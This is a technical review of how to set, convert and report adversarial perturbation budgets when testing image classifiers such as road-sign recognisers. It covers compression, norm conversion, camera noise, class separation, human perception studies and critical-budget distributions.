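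Resizing also makes the budget harder to check afterwards. When Parlayıcı and colleagues recovered the perturbation from their own files, which had a nominal budget of 16/255, they measured 16.00/255 with the interpolation method that had produced the images and 53/255 with another. The second figure presumably includes differences in how the two methods render sharp edges. A report should therefore name the interpolation method as well as the image size.

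JPEG compression discards fine detail that people rarely notice, and this often removes much of a perturbation. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), changing pixel values by one level changed a network's label for a picture of a lizard from "agama" to "rock crab". After the attacked picture was compressed, the network again labelled it "agama", with a probability of 0.96. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed compression as a defence and tested it on GTSRB. But *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) found that standard JPEG does not stop stronger attacks, because it keeps the coarser parts of a perturbation.

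It therefore matters whether the attack accounts for compression. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that choose where to click on a screenshot. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate against one model from 75% to below 21%, but the attack did not account for compression, and the paper warns that the result doesn't establish robustness to attacks that do. If a car's camera compresses its images, the tester should include that step in the system under attack. Compressing only the finished adversarial images could make the classifier look safer than it is.

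### Converting between norms

If an attack shifts every pixel value by exactly ε and clipping changes nothing, the perturbation's ℓ2 size is ε√d, where d is the number of values in the image. The table lists this size for ε = 8/255 at three resolutions, as well as the ε that would give RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Colour image | d | ℓ2 size of an 8/255 shift | Uniform shift with ℓ2 size 0.5 |
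|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 2.3 levels |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 7.0 | 0.6 levels |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.3 levels |

At 224 by 224 pixels, rounding would erase a uniform shift with an ℓ2 size of 0.5. An ℓ2 attack of that size can still succeed because it can concentrate the change on fewer pixels.

For the same reason, converting with ε√d doesn't make two budgets equivalent. An ℓ2 budget of 12.2 covers every perturbation allowed by 8/255 at that resolution, but it also lets an attacker switch about 148 values from 0 to 255. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses the formula to pair an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 for 224-by-224 images. The formula gives 4.6 before rounding, so the ℓ2 budget used is about 10% larger.

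Clipping makes a perturbation's ℓ2 size smaller than the formula ε√d gives. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) reports sizes measured after clipping on MNIST. With 784 values and a budget of 8/255, the formula gives 0.88, but the average for FGSM was 0.67. Much of an MNIST image is pure black, and clipping removes any change that would make those pixels darker.

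They also tested an attack that divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies by ε, so that only the pixel with the strongest gradient changes by the full budget. At ε = 8/255, this attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 23.2 for FGSM. Both attacks stay within the same ℓ∞ limit, but FGSM uses far more of the allowed perturbation.

Another way to compare norms is to match their effects. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) sets ε separately for each model, dataset and norm so that accuracy falls to a third of its clean value. This is useful for comparing the patterns that different norms produce, but not for comparing the robustness of classifiers, because it gives more robust classifiers larger budgets to produce the same proportional drop in accuracy.

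### Library settings and signs of a wrong scale

Attack libraries generally leave the scale to the user. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the user states the minimum and maximum of the data and can also set two normalisation values, one to subtract and one to divide by. These default to 0 and 1, which leave the data unchanged. If the user sets them, the library normalises the images itself, so ε can stay on the pixel scale.

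CleverHans, another attack library, makes clipping optional and does no preprocessing. In their *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2018), Papernot, Faghri and colleagues ask users to describe their preprocessing, but their example sentence for reporting a result gives only "eps of 0.3", with no scale. A reproducible statement for a sign classifier could read: "ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 of the full pixel range, applied to 128-by-128 colour crops after bilinear resizing and before normalisation, with the attacked images clipped to 0–255 and rounded to whole levels."

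A scale mistake is easy to spot when it makes the perturbation far too large. If the images run from 0 to 1 and the tester enters ε = 8, FGSM drives almost every value to 0 or 1, and the saved picture is coloured noise. If the images run from 0 to 255 and the tester enters ε = 0.03, accuracy barely changes, and the classifier can appear robust. Borji (2020), in *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense*, produced a similar effect on purpose by multiplying MNIST pixel values by a constant without changing ε. The classifier seemed to resist FGSM much better, but the improvement disappeared when he clipped the enlarged values back to the range from 0 to 1.

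Forgetting to divide by σ is harder to notice, because accuracy still falls smoothly as ε rises. On Inkawhich's MNIST classifier, accuracy is 99.12% with no attack, 87.43% at ε = 0.1 and 14.11% at ε = 0.3. The standard deviation of the MNIST pixels is 0.3081, so an ε of 0.3 applied to normalised values would be 0.092 on the pixel scale. Interpolating between his results suggests that accuracy would be about 89%, so a tester could report a fragile classifier as fairly robust.

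Two checks catch most of these errors. The first is to run the whole procedure with ε = 0, which should reproduce the clean accuracy exactly. If it doesn't, the normalisation or the clipping limits are probably wrong. The second is to save some attacked images, reload them and subtract the originals at the same resolution. Under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, the largest difference should be 8 levels. A difference of 2 would suggest that the tester applied 0.031 to inputs already divided by 0.229, since that gives 1.8 levels before rounding.

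## Grounds for an upper limit: the camera, the classes and human judgement

After settling the units of the budget, a tester has to choose its size. Researchers have justified an upper limit on ε by the precision of the camera, by the distance between images with different labels, and by what people notice or can still recognise. A tester can turn each of these grounds into a procedure for setting a numerical limit. For a road-sign test, these limits range from less than one pixel level to about half the pixel range, mainly because the procedures measure different things.

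### What the camera cannot record

Goodfellow and colleagues note that an 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range. They argue that a classifier should not respond to a perturbation if every change in it is smaller than that. They limit the argument to problems with well-separated classes, where no two signs differ only by amounts this small. To apply it, a tester finds the smallest step that the sensor or the file can represent and sets ε just below it.

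This argument needs no assumptions about attackers or human eyesight, and a failure at such a budget is hard to excuse. But the limit leaves very little to test, because rounding to whole levels either erases such a change or turns it into a full level, which the file does record. The argument therefore matters mainly where the vehicle's software passes unrounded values to the network. A budget of 1/255, the smallest that survives rounding, is already slightly above the limit.

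The step of 1/255 may also reflect the file format more than the camera's precision. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) presents street scenes filmed with an automotive stereo camera whose images had 16 bits per value. The dataset was also offered in 8-bit versions made with a logarithmic curve, a type of curve the paper describes as common in automotive vision. If such a curve spreads the 65,536 possible values over 256 levels, each level represents a change of about 4.4% in recorded brightness. That is about 44 of the original steps near a 16-bit value of 1,000, and about 2,200 near 50,000. A network that reads the 16-bit data can legitimately use differences that the 8-bit file discards, so the tester has to know where in the software the conversion happens.

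### What the camera records by chance

Measured noise gives a larger and more useful limit. If two frames of the same sign, taken a fraction of a second apart, differ by 3 levels, a classifier should not depend on differences of 3 levels. This extends Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from detail the camera cannot record to detail it cannot record reliably.

*Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) explains that even a perfect sensor has shot noise, because light arrives as separate photons and their number varies by chance. The sensor converts photons to electrons, and the standard deviation of the electron count is the square root of its mean. The table applies this rule to an imaginary sensor that collects 10,000 electrons in the brightest areas. It shows the noise in 8-bit levels for a linear conversion and for the logarithmic curve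 described above.

| Mean electrons | Shot noise | Share of signal | Levels, linear | Levels, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 2% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Noise, measured in levels, is greatest in the bright parts of the picture with a linear conversion and in the dark parts with the logarithmic curve. An ℓ∞ budget allows the same maximum change at every pixel, so one value of ε can match the noise in only part of the image.

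The European Machine Vision Association's EMVA 1288 standard sets out how to measure a camera's noise and gain. Its Release 4 Linear covers only cameras and sensors with a linear response, so it does not suit a vehicle camera whose output has gone through a logarithmic curve. A tester can also measure noise at the classifier's input by pointing the camera at a fixed sign under steady light, recording a few hundred frames, and running them through the vehicle's software up to the point where the budget applies. The noise is the spread of each pixel's values around that pixel's average. The tester should repeat the measurement in dim light, since the noise level may be very different.

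An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any value in the image, so the standard deviation of the noise must be converted to a largest deviation. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the largest of the 49,152 deviations in a 128-by-128 colour image is typically about 4.3 standard deviations. A standard deviation of 1 level therefore gives a budget of 4/255 or 5/255, and 2 levels gives about 9/255.

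Estimating noise from finished pictures is easier but much less reliable. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, did this for ground-based surveillance cameras that film birds and drones. They applied a standard estimator to 200 colour and 200 infrared frames and found median noise of 0.302 levels for colour and 0.638 for infrared. When they used only the upper third of each frame, which is often smooth sky, the figures fell to 0.027 and 0.047. The estimator had evidently counted a lot of scene detail as noise, and Raghavan and colleagues warn against treating its output as a sensor calibration. They used it instead as a reference for the noise they added in their benchmark. The weakest Gaussian noise there has a standard deviation of 5 levels, 16.6 times the full-frame colour estimate. Someone testing a sign classifier could likewise report ε as a multiple of measured noise.

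The main weakness of a noise-based budget is that an attack chooses the direction of each input's shift to change the classifier's output, whereas noise shifts inputs at random. In a linear unit with equal weights, the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, while the effect of random shifts of ±ε typically grows only with √n. With 49,152 inputs, an attack is about 222 times as effective as random shifts of the same size. An adversarial perturbation of one pixel level can therefore change the output as much as random shifts of 222 levels, which is most of the pixel range.

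Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits that got 89.4% of FGSM images wrong. Training with random shifts of plus or minus ε reduced this error rate only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%. A tester who finds failures at this budget should therefore check them against real noisy frames.

Besides noise, camera images can suffer from blur and bad exposure. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) simulates all three, each on a scale from 0% to 100%, where 100% is the worst distortion that is realistic in use. This is a sensible way to set an upper limit, but ε is a poor measure of blur and exposure, so they need separate tests with their own scales. For example, if blur makes the edge of a black digit a quarter white, the edge pixels change by about 64 levels. An ℓ∞ budget of 64/255 would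 cover this, but it would also let the attack change all the other pixels by up to 64 levels in any pattern.

### Half the distance between classes

Class separation gives another ground for a limit. It is the smallest distance between two images in a dataset that have different labels. Suppose the closest such pair is a "60" sign and an "80" sign, and their largest difference at any pixel value is 54 levels. Taking the halfway value everywhere produces an image within 27 levels of both. At a budget of 27/255, an attack can turn either sign into this image. Every classifier gives the image only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two signs. At 26/255, the two sets of permitted images no longer overlap.

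Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that an ε of less than half the separation is also enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Their classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An attacked image is at most ε from its original, and every image of another class is at least the separation minus ε away. The second distance is larger when ε is less than half the separation, so the correct class is still the nearest. The classifier's scores also change only gradually with distance, and they built example networks to show that such classifiers are possible on some of their datasets. They were responding to researchers who had suggested that robustness must reduce accuracy.

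They then measured the separation of four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The table converts their ℓ∞ distances to pixel levels.

| Training images | Usual budget | Smallest separation | Half of it | Separation divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 94 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 27 | 7 |
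| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 23 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the usual budgets, which fits every dataset except Restricted ImageNet, where the ratio is much higher. The distances from test images to training images of another class were slightly larger. On these datasets, then, a classifier could in principle avoid the errors that attacks cause within the usual budgets.

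Using the same measurement as an upper limit is riskier, because a single pair of images determines the limit. To get the SVHN figure, Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images: both copies of a picture that had conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture. With the duplicate left in, the separation would be zero and no budget would be acceptable. One mislabelled road sign could have the same effect. The limit also depends on the size of the dataset, since adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Closer pairs may exist among images outside the datasets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove perfect accuracy and robustness on those images.

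Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, turned the idea into a test. Three of the four authors work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, and the team wanted a distance that would not depend on anyone's view of which changes are realistic. Their procedure finds the smallest separation in the dataset, halves it, adds random noise of up to that size to each test image, and measures the relative change in accuracy:

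(accuracy with noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

For CIFAR-10 the distance is 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 27/255. A classifier that is 95% accurate on clean images and 90% accurate with noise gets a score of −0.053. The score has a clear meaning because the classes do not overlap at that distance, so an ideal classifier could have avoided the loss. Siedel and colleagues used random noise because they regard deliberate attacks as a security matter, separate from machine safety. An attack at 27/255 would be a far harsher test, and their results do not show how a classifier would perform under it.

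Even when photographs of different signs are far apart, a change of half that distance may make the label wrong. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any one pixel value. Two photographs of the same stop sign, one in sunshine and one in shade, can easily be 150 levels apart, so photographs of different signs are often far apart for reasons unrelated to the signs. The nearest image that a person would label differently may also be missing from the dataset.

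The contrast of the sign is a better guide to when this happens. If a symbol and its background differ by c levels, an attack of size ε can reduce the difference to c − 2ε. A speed-limit sign in fog might have digits at 110 and a background at 125. An attack of 8 levels can bring both to 117, erasing the digits. A sign in daylight with a contrast of 200 levels would still have 184 left. Dataset-wide separation does not reflect this difference, though it matters for signs seen at night or in bad weather.

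### Whether people notice the change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people notice small perturbations. They recruited 330 participants online, showed each of them 50 pictures of birds at 224 by 224 pixels, and asked whether each picture had been altered. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with perturbations of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, the same budgets at which the researchers measured their networks' accuracy.

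People almost always missed the smallest perturbations. A majority noticed perturbations of 4/255 and above, and at 8/255 the detection rate was over 80%. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as fully successful. They consider smaller perturbations more dangerous where a human operator oversees the system, since the operator would probably miss them.

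The survey made alterations easier to detect than in ordinary viewing. Participants saw examples of altered and unaltered pictures beforehand, knew what to look for, and saw five versions of each bird. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, gave people much less help. They showed an ImageNet photograph and an attacked copy for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and asked whether the two pictures were the same.

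Participants called 7% of the pairs different at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so a perturbation of 4/255 raised the figure by only about 7 percentage points. If the tester's limit is the largest budget that most people miss, it lies between 2/255 and 4/255 in the survey but above 8/255 in the one-second comparisons. The two studies also used different photographs and attacks, but the differences in viewing time and instructions probably explain much of the gap. Testers who set a visibility limit for road signs should therefore report how long people looked and what they knew.

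In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues asked whether any ℓp limit can match what people see. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just notice it. If people judged changes by their ℓ∞ size, they would stop at the same number of levels whichever region was changed. On the cat, the median was 35 levels for a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels and 12 levels for a square of 101 by 101. An ℓ∞ limit of 20/255 would therefore allow changes to the square that most people noticed and forbid changes to the rectangle that most people missed.

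Position matters as well as area. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture, either at random positions or around the eyes. The median was 62 levels for the scattered change and 37 for the change around the eyes. The two perturbations have the same size in every ℓp norm at any given number of levels, so these norms can't explain the difference. On a road sign, people would probably be most sensitive to changes in the digits or the symbol, where they look first.

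Sen and colleagues used only three photographs and kept the data of 42 of their 68 participants, excluding those who failed attention checks. But a single clear mismatch is enough to refute the idea that one norm fits all changes. They also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 measured perturbations with pixel norms, about half of them because other papers had.

Some measures come closer to human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS, which passes both pictures through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. Sen and colleagues found that distances in the last hidden layer of another network matched human judgement poorly. They compared individual kinds of change on single photographs, while Laidlaw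 and colleagues averaged over many photographs. LPIPS also uses several layers instead of one. Either difference could explain the disagreement. A tester who needs a visibility limit could report LPIPS next to ε, but would still have to show some of the signs to people.

A visibility limit could suit a test in which the attacker plants altered pictures in a collection that staff review, or targets a vehicle whose remote operator watches the video.

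### Whether people can still read the sign

People may notice that a picture has been tampered with and still read the sign correctly. To compare a classifier with people, the tester needs to know at what perturbation size people start to misread the sign. Researchers call an attacked picture invalid if people can no longer recognise the labelled object. It makes little sense to count the classifier's answer on such a picture as an error, because the label is no longer right.

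Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found invalid images at the conventional budget of 8/255. Their best CIFAR-10 network had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose one of the ten labels for each of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the network's errors and 7% of the test set.

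In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had in effect turned the picture into one of a different object. In the rest, no object was clear. This is direct evidence against assuming that class separation guarantees unchanged labels. Half the separation of CIFAR-10 is 27/255, but some images were already invalid at less than a third of that.

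The count of 727 is rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and the fourth judge was a model. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it had misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, and people may have found some of those hard to recognise even unaltered. The rule for validity was lenient, though, since one confident person could outvote three wrong answers. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 by 32 pixels. Distant road signs can be that small, but it does not follow that 7% of them would become unreadable at 8/255.

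The share of invalid pictures also depends on the classifier under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An ordinary network may fail because of faint patterns that mean nothing to a person, while a robust one tends to fail only when the picture starts to resemble something else. If a tester shows people only the images that fooled a weak sign classifier, people may read nearly all the signs correctly, even at a large ε. The tester would then set the budget too high for a better classifier.

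Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the budget at 8/255 and removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This raises their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, because the 7,371 correct answers are divided by 9,273 images instead of 10,000. The result is a fairer measure of the network than lowering ε for every image would give. But the approach lets testers decide which of their own classifier's failures count, and an attack on another classifier might make different images invalid. A manufacturer that excludes images should publish both accuracy figures and use judges from outside the company.

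*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) used a criterion closer to driving, which was whether a person could confidently tell from the picture what the driver should do. The software tests driver-assistance systems with more than 30 kinds of image change, including noise, blur, fog and snow. For each kind that does not move from frame to frame, three assessors independently increased the strength until a person could no longer confidently tell. They agreed on a threshold, set the maximum just below it, and divided the range into five equal steps.

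Asking whether people would still choose the right action is useful because some misreadings matter much more than others. People who mistake a "60" for an "80" choose the wrong action, but they may still know to slow down when they see a blurred warning sign. For the same reason, this test is looser than one that requires the sign's exact name. The evidence for the thresholds is weak because it comes from visual inspection by three people. The thresholds also apply to changes such as fog and blur, which are not chosen to make the classifier fail. Leonhard and colleagues therefore offer a procedure for setting ε, but no value that a tester could copy.

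For road signs, a tester could combine the two approaches as follows.

1. Attack the signs at several budgets, using the most robust sign classifier available as well as the one under test.
2. Show the results to people outside the project, with only one version of each sign per person, and mix in unaltered signs.
3. Ask each person to name the sign from the full list and to say what a driver should do.
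4. Set the limit at the largest ε where people make hardly more mistakes than on the unaltered signs.

If people in such a study read 300 attacked signs without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. But with 43 classes, that is only about seven readings per class, far too few to show that every type of sign remains readable. The tester should concentrate on pairs of signs that differ by a few strokes, such as "60" and "80", and on signs with low contrast.

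### The ceiling at half the pixel range

Regardless of how people judge the pictures, the test becomes meaningless at ε = 128/255, just over 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues noted that an attack can then turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey picture only one label, which is wrong for every image from another class, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class. With 43 equally common sign classes, that is 1 in 43, or 2.3%.

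Most photographs lose their content at much smaller budgets. If the values in a picture run from 40 to 180, an attack of 70 levels can make it plain grey. The largest budget that Lu and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used in their earlier driving studies was 51 levels. By the contrast rule, a perturbation of that size can erase any symbol that differs from its background by up to 102 levels.

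Handwritten digits allow unusually large budgets because their contrast is close to the maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues justify their MNIST budget of 0.25 by noting that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink. Ink can fall from 1 to 0.75 and blank paper can rise from 0 to 0.25, which leaves half the original contrast, and they report that people read such digits without difficulty. A road sign in shade has less contrast, so the same reasoning would not justify a budget of 0.25 for it.

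A tester may still want to extend a graph towards the ceiling to see where accuracy is lowest. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which measures robustness over a range of budgets, warns that if the upper end is too high, images can saturate and accuracy then tends towards chance. Some of its CIFAR-10 curves rise again at large budgets, though this does not mean that the classifier is more robust there.

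### What each ground permits for road signs

The table gives a provisional limit for an 8-bit road-sign test on each ground. The storage limit and the grey-image ceiling follow from arithmetic. Every other figure comes from other kinds of picture or from an assumed noise level, so the tester would have to replace it with a measurement on the vehicle's own camera and signs. Readability should override the other grounds. If the limit based on camera noise were 9/255 but people began to misread foggy signs at 6/255, the tester should treat the foggy signs separately, because the tester could learn nothing about the classifier from its errors on unreadable images.

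| Ground | Provisional limit | Purpose it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Storage precision | Below 1/255 | Finding responses to changes that carry no information, whatever the aim of the test |
| Camera noise | About 4/255 to 9/255, if the standard deviation is 1 to 2 levels | Testing for failures caused by chance variation |
| Class separation | Below half the measured distance, which would be 26/255 for CIFAR-10 | Comparing classifiers on one dataset at a distance where errors are avoidable in principle |
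| Visibility | 2/255 if people are looking for changes; possibly 8/255 if they only glance | Testing against an attacker who must get images past a person |
| Readability | No general figure; 8/255 was already too high for some CIFAR-10 images | Comparing the classifier with people |
| Uniform grey | Below 128/255 | Marking the end of a graph, never a pass mark |

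## Measuring misclassification across a range of budgets

The misclassification rate at the largest ε tested does not show how a classifier performs at smaller values. Suppose two sign classifiers both misclassify half their test images at 8/255. One may already misclassify nearly as many at 1/255, while the other makes no errors until ε reaches 7/255. To distinguish them, a tester has to measure the misclassification rate at several budgets.

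### Each image has its own critical budget

For one image and one classifier, the critical budget is the largest ε at which no permitted change causes an error. An ideal attack, one that finds an error whenever one exists, succeeds on an image when ε exceeds its critical budget. Its success rate at ε is therefore the share of initially correct images whose critical budget is below ε. Suppose a classifier gets ten images right, with critical budgets of 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 2.2, 2.6, 3.5, 4.8, 6.1 and 9.0 in units of 1/255. An ideal attack succeeds on four of the ten images at 2/255, seven at 4/255 and nine at 8/255.

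An image's critical budget is the smallest ε at which a permitted perturbation can make the classifier mislabel it. F(ε) is the share of correctly classified images whose critical budget is at most ε, so robust accuracy at ε is clean accuracy × (1 − F(ε)). F never falls as ε grows, because a budget of 4/255 permits every change that 2/255 does. A real attack misses some perturbations that cause errors, so it overestimates some critical budgets and shifts the measured curve towards higher ε.

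The whole curve contains much more information than one point on it. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of two models with zero robust accuracy at the same budget, where one withstands every change up to just below that budget and the other withstands almost none. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) adds that choosing a single budget requires knowing in advance how large a perturbation matters, which may not be possible. With a curve, a reader concerned about camera noise can look up the result at 3/255, and one comparing the classifier with people can use a larger budget.

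### The threshold of a linear classifier

A tester can calculate the critical budget of a linear classifier exactly. Suppose the classifier tells stop signs from yield signs by the score w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w holds one weight for each value, and b is a constant. A positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "yield". If an image of a stop sign has a positive score m, called its margin, an attack must lower the score by more than m to change the classification to "yield".

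The most damaging change is the FGSM step, which moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of its weight and so lowers the score by

ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of the weights, is the sum of their absolute values. If clipping does not interfere, the classifier fails once ε exceeds m/‖w‖₁.

Suppose the margin is 1, the average absolute weight is 0.01, and pixel values range from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so ‖w‖₁ is 30.72 and the critical budget is 1/30.72 = 0.0326, or about 8.3/255. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, so ‖w‖₁ is 491.52 and the critical budget is about 0.5/255, a sixteenth of that for the smaller image.

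This comparison assumes that the margin and the average weight stay the same at the higher resolution, but they may change. If the larger image repeats each pixel of the smaller one in a 4-by-4 block, a classifier can divide each original weight equally among the 16 copies. ‖w‖₁ is then unchanged, and the critical budget is still 8.3/255. Higher resolution gives an attack more values to change, but how much this lowers the critical budget depends on how the classifier uses them.

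The same formula explains why some accuracy curves drop sharply. All images share the same ‖w‖₁, so only their margins make their critical budgets differ. If every margin lies between 0.9 and 1.1, every 32-by-32 image fails between about 7.5/255 and 9.1/255. The classifier then makes no new errors at 7/255 and misclassifies every image at 10/255. If the margins range from 0.1 to 5, the failures are spread from 0.8/255 to 41.5/255 and the curve has no obvious threshold.

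With more than two classes, each wrong label has its own margin and weight difference, and therefore its own threshold. The smallest of these thresholds is the critical budget. Adding classes to a fixed linear classifier can therefore lower an image's critical budget but never raise it. In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights and varies from image to image. A tester can estimate the critical budget by dividing the margin by the ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient, but the estimate may be poor because the gradient also changes as the perturbation grows.

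### Searching for critical budgets with a verifier

An attack that succeeds at 4/255 proves that the critical budget is below 4/255, but a failed attack does not prove that it is higher. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time and memory, either finds a change within the budget that causes an error or proves that none exists.

Bosman and colleagues used a verifier to find the critical budgets of handwritten digits for 12 ordinary MNIST networks. They ran a binary search over 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, spaced about half a level apart. If the verifier proved an image robust at one value, they tried a larger one, and if it found an error, they tried a smaller one. Because a single query could take up to an hour, they ran two at once and cancelled either one if the other's result made it redundant. For example, a proof that an image is robust at 0.2 also covers 0.1.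 The search took about 12 queries per image on average.

Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training and first 100 test images and kept those that each network classified correctly. The mean critical budget on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the networks, or about 7 to 17 levels. For 11 of the 12 networks, they found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the critical budgets follow a bell curve. They also found no significant difference between training and test images.

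A test on about 100 images can easily miss a moderate departure from the log-normal shape. With 400 images, the same test rejected that shape, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values. Kielhöfer (2024), in *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, studied three of the networks on about 1,000 test images each. He estimated the budget below which 5% of correctly classified images fail, first without assuming any distribution and then by fitting a log-normal to about 30 images. He repeated the second method 100 times for each network, and 81 to 95 of the resulting intervals, depending on the network, overlapped the one from the full sample. He concludes that the distributions are close to log-normal but that the assumption is too restrictive for reliable estimates.

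A tester can therefore use a log-normal curve to plan which budgets to measure, but should not use it to predict rare failures at very small budgets. A tester also cannot safely assume the same shape for a network trained to resist attacks. Of the four adversarially trained versions of two MNIST networks, three departed from a log-normal distribution on both training and test images, and the fourth did so on test images.

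On GTSRB road signs, the pattern was roughly the reverse for two fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Results for the ordinary versions of both networks departed from a log-normal distribution. Results for the adversarially trained versions were consistent with one for the smaller network and mixed for the larger. The verifier left many queries unresolved, so these results are weak evidence about the distribution's true shape.

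Verification took a lot of computation even for these small networks. Bosman and colleagues used about 3,795 hours of graphics-card time, more than five months on a single card, to test 100 training and 100 test images of road signs. Depending on the network, 25% to 100% of the correctly classified test images had at least one unresolved query between the largest budget proved robust and the smallest known to cause an error. The average gap between those two budgets ranged from about 1 to 12 levels. With a gap of 12 levels, a critical budget could be anywhere from 0 to 12/255, which covers most budgets in common use. Testers will have to rely on attacks for most sign classifiers.

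### What a log-normal distribution implies

A log-normal distribution of critical budgets has two parameters: the median M, and the log-spread s, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. The share of initially correct images that fail at ε is

F(ε) = Φ( (ln ε − ln M) / s )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a sign classifier has a median of 2/255 and a log-spread of 0.5.

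| Budget | z = (ln ε − ln M)/s | Initially correct images that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | −2.77 | 0.3% |
| 1/255 | −1.39 | 8% |
| 2/255 | 0 | 50% |
| 4/255 | 1.39 | 92% |
| 8/255 | 2.77 | 99.7% |

Each doubling of the budget adds 1.39 to z. The failure rate rises from 10% to 90% between about 1.1/255 and 3.8/255. On a graph that runs from 0 to 64/255, this rise would look almost vertical near the left edge, even though the critical budgets of individual images differ considerably. If the log-spread were 1 instead of 0.5, the median would be the same but the rise would be much more gradual, with 24% of images failing at 1/255 and 92% at 8/255.

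A tester who started at 8/255 would see this classifier fail on almost every image and would not learn that it withstands attacks on 92% of correctly classified images at 1/255. If the camera's noise is below one intensity level, the 1/255 result may be the most useful one in the test.

### Measured falls under AutoAttack

Most published tests report only one or two budgets, but Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack at four. They trained each network five times and reported the mean accuracy. The table gives their results for networks trained normally and for networks trained on images perturbed with PGD at a budget of 8/255. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers. The CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the bird photographs are 224 by 224.

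| Images and network | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 91.67% | 39.15% | 6.46% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 74.39% | 68.33% | 62.14% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 70.90% | 14.42% | 1.82% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 53.98% | 47.05% | 40.75% | 29.83% | 14.76% |
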